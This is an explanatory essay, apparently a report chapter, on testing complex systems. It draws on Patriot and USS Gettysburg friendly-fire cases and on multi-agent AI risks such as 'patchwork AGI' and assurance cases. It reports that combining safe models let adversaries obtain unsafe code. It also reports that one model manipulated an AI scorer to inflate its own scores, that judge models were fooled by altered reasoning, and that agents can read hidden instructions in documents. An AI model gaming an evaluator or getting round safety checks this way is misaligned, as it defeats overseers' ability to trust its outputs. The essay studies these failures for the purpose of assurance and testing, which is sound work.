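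| Instructions to aircrew | The guidance on flying without working identification equipment was misleading |

These factors made one another worse. Patriot queries aircraft by radio, and friendly ones should reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply, and the computer's rules treated silence as one sign of a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, so they lacked a wider picture of the aircraft nearby. The poor connection may also have made it harder to get the missing codes. If so, the late shipment weakened both the identification check and the crew's knowledge of nearby aircraft.

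A procedure existed for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, but the Tornado's crew could use it only if they knew theirs had failed. The board thought if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The importance of the missing codes is less clear. They could have saved the Tornado only if its unencrypted identification signal was still working, and a power failure may have disabled all its identification signals.

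The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how a Patriot battery reported the jet to a command centre as an Iraqi missile. The command centre and a second battery also mistook the jet for a missile, and the second battery concluded that it was the missile's target. Each report made the operators more confident in the other reports.

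Agreement like this is strong evidence only if the observers make mistakes independently. Suppose each battery mistakes one such jet in 100 for a missile. If their errors are independent, both will misidentify one jet in 10,000. If whatever fools one battery also fools the other, both will misidentify one in 100, and the second report will raise confidence without adding evidence. The public summary does not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile, so it is unclear how independent the batteries' errors were.

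Patriot batteries were also at risk from friendly aircraft. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a US F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery because he believed its radar had targeted his aircraft, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

### Where the inquiries disagree

US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the Tornado's misidentification to the aircraft's faulty equipment. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The RAF board also found that the crew had followed the rules, but it included those rules among the causes. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame".

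Central Command was right that a reply from the Tornado would have prevented the shooting, but narrower classification rules or a short delay would probably have prevented it too. When several changes could each have prevented an accident, there is no correct percentage of blame for each, just as there is no fixed share of the guarded site's success for each part. The choice of explanation still affects who has to fix the problem, which is the RAF if the aircraft's equipment is blamed and the US Army if the classification rules are.

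The inquiries treated the crews' actions differently in the two cases. NBC News reports that soldiers violated the procedures for preparing to launch at the F/A-18, although Central Command disciplined nobody.

The Defense Science Board considered the incidents together and focused on the wider system. It identified three shortfalls:

- The encrypted identification system performed very poorly.
- The various air defence systems did not share a common picture of the sky.
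- Patriot operated largely automatically and its operators learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack but not this war.

The third problem depends partly on the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles. The war involved about 41,000 coalition flights and nine missiles that threatened defended areas. Suppose Patriot mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones, and a crew that always trusted it would be wrong about 31% of the time. With the same error rate and 1,000 enemy missiles, the crew would be wrong about 0.4% of the time. Trusting the software could therefore be a good policy in a war with many enemy missiles but a terrible one in a war with few. Testers would not discover this if they only fired missiles at Patriot.

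There is also disagreement about the operators. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that the general in charge of air defence artillery was concerned about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", and asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate. In the Tornado case, at least, the crew had been trained to trust the automation, so telling them to be more vigilant would not have been enough.

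*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the risks from interacting AI systems, describes the Tornado's loss as a failure to override an automated system within a minute. But according to the RAF board, the crew made the decision and launched the missile. If the board is right, requiring a person to approve each launch would not have saved the Tornado, because a person did approve that launch. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, which would help most if operators also got better information.

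Earlier exercises had revealed the danger. UPI (2003) describes one that simulated a battle with jammed radios and identification signals. When friendly jets strayed into areas reserved for missiles, Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50% of the time. Restoring the identification signals reduced this to 6%. A 1993 test of several air defence systems in crowded airspace also produced results that the National Research Council later called "disturbing". The Defense Science Board said training exercises had often shown that the identification system performed poorly, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a lasting fix.

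A more recent case shows why analysts should include commands to stop. On 22 December 2024, the warship USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* quotes the Navy's finding that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, even as word spread that it might be friendly fire. In STPA's terms, the command to fire was harmful, and the command to cease fire was missing when it was needed. As with Patriot, there was no single cause. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes many contributing problems, some systemic.

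### Groups that overcome their members' limits

A combination can also gain a capability nobody wanted. Hammond and colleagues argue that this could undermine the common view that an AI system is safe because there are important things it cannot do. One system may work only in a narrow field, while another may be unable to plan far ahead or remember much, but each may supply what the other lacks. The group could then be dangerous even though tests of its members found no danger.

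Narrow tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and making new chemicals might, when combined, be able to design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. A harmless example from machine learning, the "actor-critic" system, shows that combining components can produce new capabilities. One component chooses actions without looking ahead and the other only evaluates them, yet together they can learn to plan for the long term.

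Hammond and colleagues also suggest that a group could behave as if it had a goal that none of its members has. Moderation bots on a social network, each built to increase engagement or remove disliked posts, might together shift users' political views in a consistent direction. Saying that the group has a goal means only that this description helps predict what it will do.

They call discussion of such effects among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative", and say they know of no example of collective agency that involves advanced agents or poses an obvious risk. The best demonstration they cite is a swarm of simple robots that built large structures without central coordination, as termites do.

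The argument therefore establishes a possibility but not its likelihood. Complementary parts do not always work together. The eight agents, for example, could not agree on when to round an invoice. But someone who wants to misuse a group of systems can keep trying until the parts work together.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave a 21.5% probability that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years if current practices continued. This estimate covers dangerous capabilities in general, so it does not show how much of the risk the experts would attribute to groups of otherwise safe systems.

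### Could general intelligence first appear in a network?

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means one system that can do any task people routinely do. They argue that this range of abilities might first appear in a network of narrower agents, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

They illustrate this with a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse trends. A fourth assigns the work and combines the results. A large enough network might cover most human tasks by passing each one to whichever agent does it best.

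This could happen because specialised agents may be cheaper than a powerful general model for many jobs, and because shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use one another. The change could be gradual, or sudden if the software for assigning tasks improves. People might not notice at first, because nobody would have to build or release a single general system.

There are several objections, some of which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves:

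- *One model may be enough.* They point out that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Current models often complete tasks that take a day or more, so a single model has fewer gaps for others to fill.
- *Coordination costs money.* Tomašev and colleagues expect specialists to remain slightly cheaper even if the best general models become much cheaper. But suppose a specialist charges 8 cents for a task and a general model charges 10. If finding the specialist and checking its work costs 3 cents, the general model is the better deal.
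- *Teams are not better at everything.* In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams beat a single agent at financial analysis but did worse at planning. The single agent could also complete some of the financial tasks, so that ability did not belong only to the team.
- *People may supply the missing abilities.* A network that can hire human experts could do almost anything, which makes the idea trivial. Tomašev and colleagues reply that the network would still count, in a weaker sense, if people did only narrow tasks while the agents set the goals and coordinated the work.

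These objections make it less likely that a network will get there first, but they don't rule it out. A network can include the best general model, so it may be able to do things that the model cannot do alone.

To recognise a patchwork AGI, Tomašev and colleagues would look for groups that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve, across many fields. They would also monitor how quickly new collaborations produce new abilities and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. The first is a test of complementarity on a very large scale. It would be hard to carry out because each member would have to be tested alone, and agents can copy themselves, create other agents or disappear.

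As a defence, they propose keeping agents in controlled markets, with safety requirements for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or stop activity that looked dangerous. They argue that interactions between agents could be easier to observe and regulate than the reasoning inside one powerful system.

That may be true in a market whose owner can enforce its rules, but the network that worries them most would form spontaneously, possibly with no central control. In Maier's terms, they propose the safeguards of a directed system for what may be a virtual one. They also acknowledge that the layers of defence work well together only if their failures are largely uncorrelated.

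### Combinations of safe models

There is firmer evidence for a simpler danger, in which a person deliberately combines models to get round their limits. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. In one experiment, two models together produced unsafe code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

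Having two chances instead of one explains only part of the increase. If each model succeeded 3% of the time independently, at least one would succeed in about 6% of attempts. The rest of the increase came from combining the models. The exact percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that testing each model separately can miss a serious risk. Jones and colleagues concluded that adversarial testing should cover more than single models.

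In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, developers still tested the security of their most advanced models only individually.

They also tested a different kind of combination, in which one model checks another's work. They trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate language models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another model would do the scoring, but never when told that a person would.

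Some of the manipulated scores were 1,000 on a scale from 0 to 10. A range check would catch those, but not a bad review with a manipulated score of 9. These cases show that adding a model as a safety check can create a new target for manipulation. The 4% does not show how often an ordinary model would manipulate scores, because the training documents had introduced the idea.

A later study by Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) also found harm without an attacker. Teams of agents sometimes gave up much more safety than a single agent based on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that people and AI systems repeatedly run adversarial tests on whole groups of agents, with the authority to halt the agents' interactions until someone fixes a serious fault. The Patriot exercises seem to have lacked that authority.

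No developer can test every combination. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and other companies keep releasing more models. A developer can instead choose a few partner models that don't share the new model's main limits, test them with it before release, and repeat the tests when a more capable partner becomes available.

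## Joining the evidence into a judgment that can expire

Nobody can test every combination, so at some point someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to rely on. An *assurance case* sets out the reasons for that decision as a structured argument that links evidence to a claim about a system in use. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into three elements:

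- *Claim:* what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use.
- *Evidence:* what people have observed about the system.
- *Argument:* why evidence gathered under test conditions supports a claim about the system in use.

The argument is easy to leave out, because a claim with a thick file of test results beside it already looks convincing.

### A short case for the guarded site

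Suppose the owner of the guarded site wants a probability of interruption higher than 0.61. The owner moves the hut closer, which saves the team a minute, and buys outer sensors that detect 90% of climbers. The formula now gives 0.90. The owner then pays someone to climb the fence once a night for 30 nights. The guards stop 28 of the 30 attempts, which is just enough to support a rate of at least 80% at 95% confidence.

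The claim is still that, under the owner's stated conditions, the guards stop at least 80% of lone intruders before they reach the building and waste no more than two call-outs a night. The case for it might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The parts are good enough | Measured detection rates and response times, which give 0.90 in the formula | Heavy rain may blind two lines at once |
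| The whole site works | The guards stopped 28 of 30 climbers | The wind never rose above 25 kilometres an hour, and the claim covers 40 |
| The guards rarely go out for nothing | 22 wasted call-outs in 30 nights, and never more than two in one night | Foxes may be more active in spring |
| There is no easy way round the sensors | Climbers who compared notes for a month found no gap | A former employee may know more than they did |
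| Ordinary nights are like trial nights (**weakest link**) | None | The operator knew that someone would climb every night |

The owner could easily remove some of these doubts, for example by waiting for windier nights or lowering the limit in the claim to 25 kilometres an hour.

The last row is more serious. During the trial there was an intruder every night, but a real one might come once a year. At 60 false alarms an hour, the operator would dismiss about 260,000 of them between intruders. An operator who expects a climber tonight probably looks at the screen more carefully than one who has not seen a climber for months. If the operator's success rate on ordinary nights were 70% instead of 90%, the probability of interruption would fall from 0.90 to 0.78, and the site would miss its target.

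More climbs on announced nights would not help show whether the trial results apply to ordinary nights. Ten surprise climbs spread over a year would provide better evidence of that, though they would give a less precise estimate of the success rate.

### The assumption behind staged testing

Testers usually start with the parts and work up to the whole, checking only what is new at each stage. Richard and colleagues point out that this saves effort only if a part's behaviour in its own test is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the whole, and if testers can reason about the whole from the parts and their specified interactions.

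A fence sensor meets the first condition fairly well, because it detects a climber in the same way whoever is watching the screen. The operator does not meet it, because the same person gets slower when the owner adds sensors. The condition is even harder for language-model agents to meet. An embedded agent receives text that another agent has just written, which may be unlike anything the testers gave it, and nobody specified the interaction in advance.

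Richard and colleagues collected 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and worked out what each practice takes for granted. They describe four ways in which staged testing can fail for teams of agents:

- *Behaviour traceable to no part.* The team does something that no single agent's behaviour explains. The nine agents that wasted capacity by all choosing between two services in the same way are a mild example, because each choice was reasonable by itself.
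- *Valid outputs that conflict.* In one of the review's invented scenarios, three agents plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection for the same campaign. Each plan is sound, but they assume different timetables and positions for the troops. The fault does not exist until someone combines the plans.
- *Errors that spread.* A mistake can gain authority each time an agent passes it on. One agent writes that a boat is "possibly" hostile, the next leaves out "possibly", and a third plans around a hostile boat.
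- *Effects of how the parts are connected.* In work that the review cites, the choice of software for connecting agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model. A good score for the model therefore covers only part of the system.

Testing the whole team only partly solves the problem. The number of possible interactions grows quickly with each added agent, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy found that differences between two arrangements can be smaller than the variation between runs of the same one.

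The review has little direct evidence for its argument. Richard and colleagues ran no tests. They inferred how agents strain each method from descriptions of both, and most of the relevant literature predates the deployment of such agents. They also interviewed about a dozen experts, chosen through personal contacts. Classified programmes and informal practice may already deal with some of the gaps.

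Their finding that agents weaken all eight assumptions they identified is also less striking than it sounds. The analysis recorded how an agent would violate each assumption, and one could do much the same for a newly hired guard, who also remembers things, changes priorities and decides where to look for information. Organisations still rely on guards, but they supervise them and don't treat one good job interview as proof of how a guard will behave in ten years.

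### Repairing the argument

Richard and colleagues think evidence can support narrower claims even where it cannot support a broad one. They first suggest trusting an agent only in a stated role and context. They borrow this from automated driving, where developers declare the roads, weather and speeds they designed a car for and test it within those limits. Such limits are much harder to declare for a battlefield, because an opponent will try to create conditions outside them.

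A tester can also vary the team's organisation and connections, just as they would vary conditions like rain or darkness at the guarded site. Three models, two ways of organising the team and two ways of sharing information make 12 arrangements. If all of them attempt the same tasks, the results show how much depends on the model and how much on the connections. With more choices, the tester would need a design that covers every pair of conditions in a few runs. Such designs assume that most faults are caused by only a few conditions acting together, and Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has confirmed this for teams of agents.

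To find out how errors spread, testers can insert faults at the handovers. They take a correct message from an earlier run, alter it to reproduce one of the 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues found in agent teams, and see whether the next agent notices. At the guarded site, for example, they could change the tracker's report to a position 50 metres from the real one. This method tests how a team responds to faults that someone has anticipated, so it may reveal little about new ones.

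A separate checking agent at each handover could also catch errors during normal use. It would be good at rejecting messages with missing or impossible values but poor at rejecting well-formed but wrong ones. For example, a checker that lacks the rounding rule would accept an incorrect tax of $3.33.

### Contracts that hold most of the time

The interface contract between the tracker and the drone was a firm guarantee. An agent built on a language model cannot provide one, because it may respond differently to the same input. Richard and colleagues describe the *behavioural contracts* that Bhardwaj proposed in 2026. An agent satisfies such a contract if it behaves as specified with at least a stated probability.

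Such guarantees weaken quickly along a chain. Suppose a task passes through eight handovers, and the contract at each one holds in at least 95% of runs. If the failures always fall in different runs, up to 8 × 5% = 40% of runs contain a broken contract, so the guarantee for the whole chain is only 60%. If the failures are independent, the figure is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To guarantee 90% whatever the pattern of failures, each contract would have to hold in 98.75% of runs. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes 239 failure-free trials at each handover.

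The trials also have to use messages like those the neighbouring agent writes. If the testers' inputs are tidier, the measured probability applies to a situation that may never occur.

When keeping a rule 95% of the time isn't enough, software can check each action before the agent carries it out and block any that breaks the rule. These rules have to be written carefully, as an example from Richard and colleagues shows. A planning system proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas and, an hour before an attack, moving the unit that protects the main force. A program that checks only the type of action would treat both as "reassign a unit", but only the second could lose the battle. A rule could require a commander's approval before anyone moves a protecting unit, but no rule of this kind can capture everything in an instruction such as "keep the main force safe".

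### Records of who passed what to whom

When a team fails, its logs should show where the error began. They therefore need to record the source, time and supporting evidence of each message, and who gave whom the authority to act at each handover. They should also separate observations from inferences, because inferences can go out of date. If radar detected a boat at 04:10, that observation stays true, but the inference that the boat is heading for the port may be wrong by 04:30.

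A log shows which messages and memories the agents used before a failure, but not which of them caused it. Testers can get closer to the cause by replaying the run with only one memory changed. But the replay covers only what the log captured, and it requires developers to have labelled each memory when the agent stored it. Richard and colleagues found little sign that people do this in practice.

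Testers also often use another language model to read long logs. In one study the review cites, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the share of bad runs that the judging model wrongly accepted rose by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using such models to sort and explore results, but not to certify a system.

### When evidence expires

Even a good assurance case describes the system as it was during the tests. Several kinds of change can make it out of date:

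| Change | At the guarded site | In a team of agents |
|---|---|---|
| A new member | A drone joins, and its draught sets off the fence sensors | A new agent sends messages that the others misread |
| A changed model | An update to the labelling software makes it mistake more people for animals | The provider replaces the model behind one agent |
| Accumulated memory | The operator learns that one sensor "only ever sees foxes" and stops checking it | An agent stores a guess and later treats it as a fact |
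| A different crew | A new operator takes twice as long per alarm | New users accept recommendations that the old ones questioned |
| A new opponent | A burglar throws stones to draw the guards away | Someone hides instructions in a document that an agent will read |

Adding a member to a team invalidates more of the earlier evidence than people expect, because testing the new member alone provides little evidence about the new team. Richard and colleagues quote Reid and colleagues' rule that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

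Accumulated memory is the hardest change to notice. In another of the review's scenarios, an AI system maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group and passes it from one watch to the next, along with its own earlier inferences, which it does not mark as inferences. The system now behaves differently than it did in the test, but its software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a retest. Wiping its memory before each watch would keep the test results valid but remove the ability the navy bought it for.

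One remedy is to keep a copy of the system as it was when it passed. Testers periodically give that copy and the current system the same sample of real inputs and compare their responses. As in any comparison of agents, they first need to know how much the responses of two identical copies differ.

The software should compare each month's results with that fixed copy, not just with the previous month's. Suppose a team's success rate starts at 90% and falls by 2 percentage points a month, and the software raises an alert for a drop of more than 3 points. If it compares each month only with the one before, it never raises an alert, even though the rate is down to 78% after six months. Comparing with the original 90% triggers an alert in the second month.

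### Rules for retesting

The simplest rule is to retest at fixed intervals. The guarded site's owner could arrange one surprise climb a month and investigate if the guards miss two of any six. If the guards' true success rate dropped from 90% to 60%, six climbs would have a 77% chance of triggering an investigation, compared with 11% if nothing had changed. These tests would reveal most large changes, but that could take half a year, and a burglar who knows about the gap behind the bins could get in on any night before then.

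Retesting after every declared change is faster, and testers already do this with software releases. But it can require a lot of testing. If a team has eight agents and each gets a new model four times a year, testers must run 32 retests a year. They will also miss any change that nobody declares, including a new opponent. In a system of systems, the people responsible for the whole may not even learn of declared changes. Honour notes that each owner's tests can guide the engineering of the whole. For example, if the police test new radios, the site's owner should ask them for the measured delay.

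Richard and colleagues also discuss reopening approval whenever the system's measured behaviour changes, an idea they trace to practice in aviation and nuclear power. This can catch undeclared changes such as accumulated memory. Its weakness is that nobody has established how large a change in a team of agents should prompt a retest, and the review lists this among the main unresolved questions.

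Medical device regulation offers a way to avoid treating every change alike. The US Food and Drug Administration lets device makers submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which sets out the changes they expect to make and how they will test each one. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, but anything outside the plan needs a fresh review.

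The owner of the guarded site might likewise agree in advance that the guards can switch to any radio that passes 50 test calls with a delay under two seconds, because radios affect the outcome mainly through delay and lost messages. A new labelling program would not qualify, since it changes which alarms the operator sees and could give intruders a new way in.

Someone also has to be responsible for the doubts that remain. Richard and colleagues recommend giving each an owner and stating when the evidence expires. For the guarded site, the case could end with a paragraph like this:

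> This case lapses after twelve months, or sooner if the operator or response team changes, anyone updates the labelling software, or the guards miss two of any six surprise climbs. When it lapses, the site manager posts an extra guard until a new trial is complete.

The last sentence matters most in practice, because an owner with no fallback will be under strong pressure to decide that the old evidence is still good enough.

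### Agent Network and the official position

All of this applies to systems the US military is now buying. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced a project called Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders within seconds. The department's chief AI office leads the project with three regional commands. Agent Network builds on technology from Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven targeting system, and from Lumbra, a newer company.

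The announcement promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. It gives no test methods, pass criteria or rules for retesting, which a press release would not be expected to include. As of early December 2026, the department does not appear to have published a test plan or any results.

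Officials recognise the problem. The same AI office's 2024 guidance on testing integrated AI systems, which Richard and colleagues cite, already covers behaviour that testers cannot trace to a single component. Putting such guidance into practice has been harder. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October GAO report in which officials said that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

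The department's independent test office has also lost staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts since May 2025 had reduced its capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list, and that some remaining staff were responsible for programmes outside their expertise. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that by February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 projects in a fast-track scheme for new weapons. It is not clear whether the test office oversees Agent Network. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the department renamed its chief AI office in November, but that the office's mission and existing programmes continue unchanged.

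An assurance case for Agent Network would need evidence about its commanders as well as its agents. Richard and colleagues left human supervision out of their assessment of remedies, because it depends on methods for studying people that their review did not cover. They do explain that a high approval rate would prove little, because commanders approve more recommendations both when the recommendations get better and when approving becomes a habit. Testers could distinguish the two by planting options based on false or outdated information during exercises and counting how many the commanders reject.

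The results would apply to the commanders who took part, and the group of users can change quickly. In September 2026 a senior official said that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), so at least half of its users had joined within nine months. If Agent Network grows at a similar pace, a test of how well its first users catch bad options could be out of date within a year, even if nobody changes the software.
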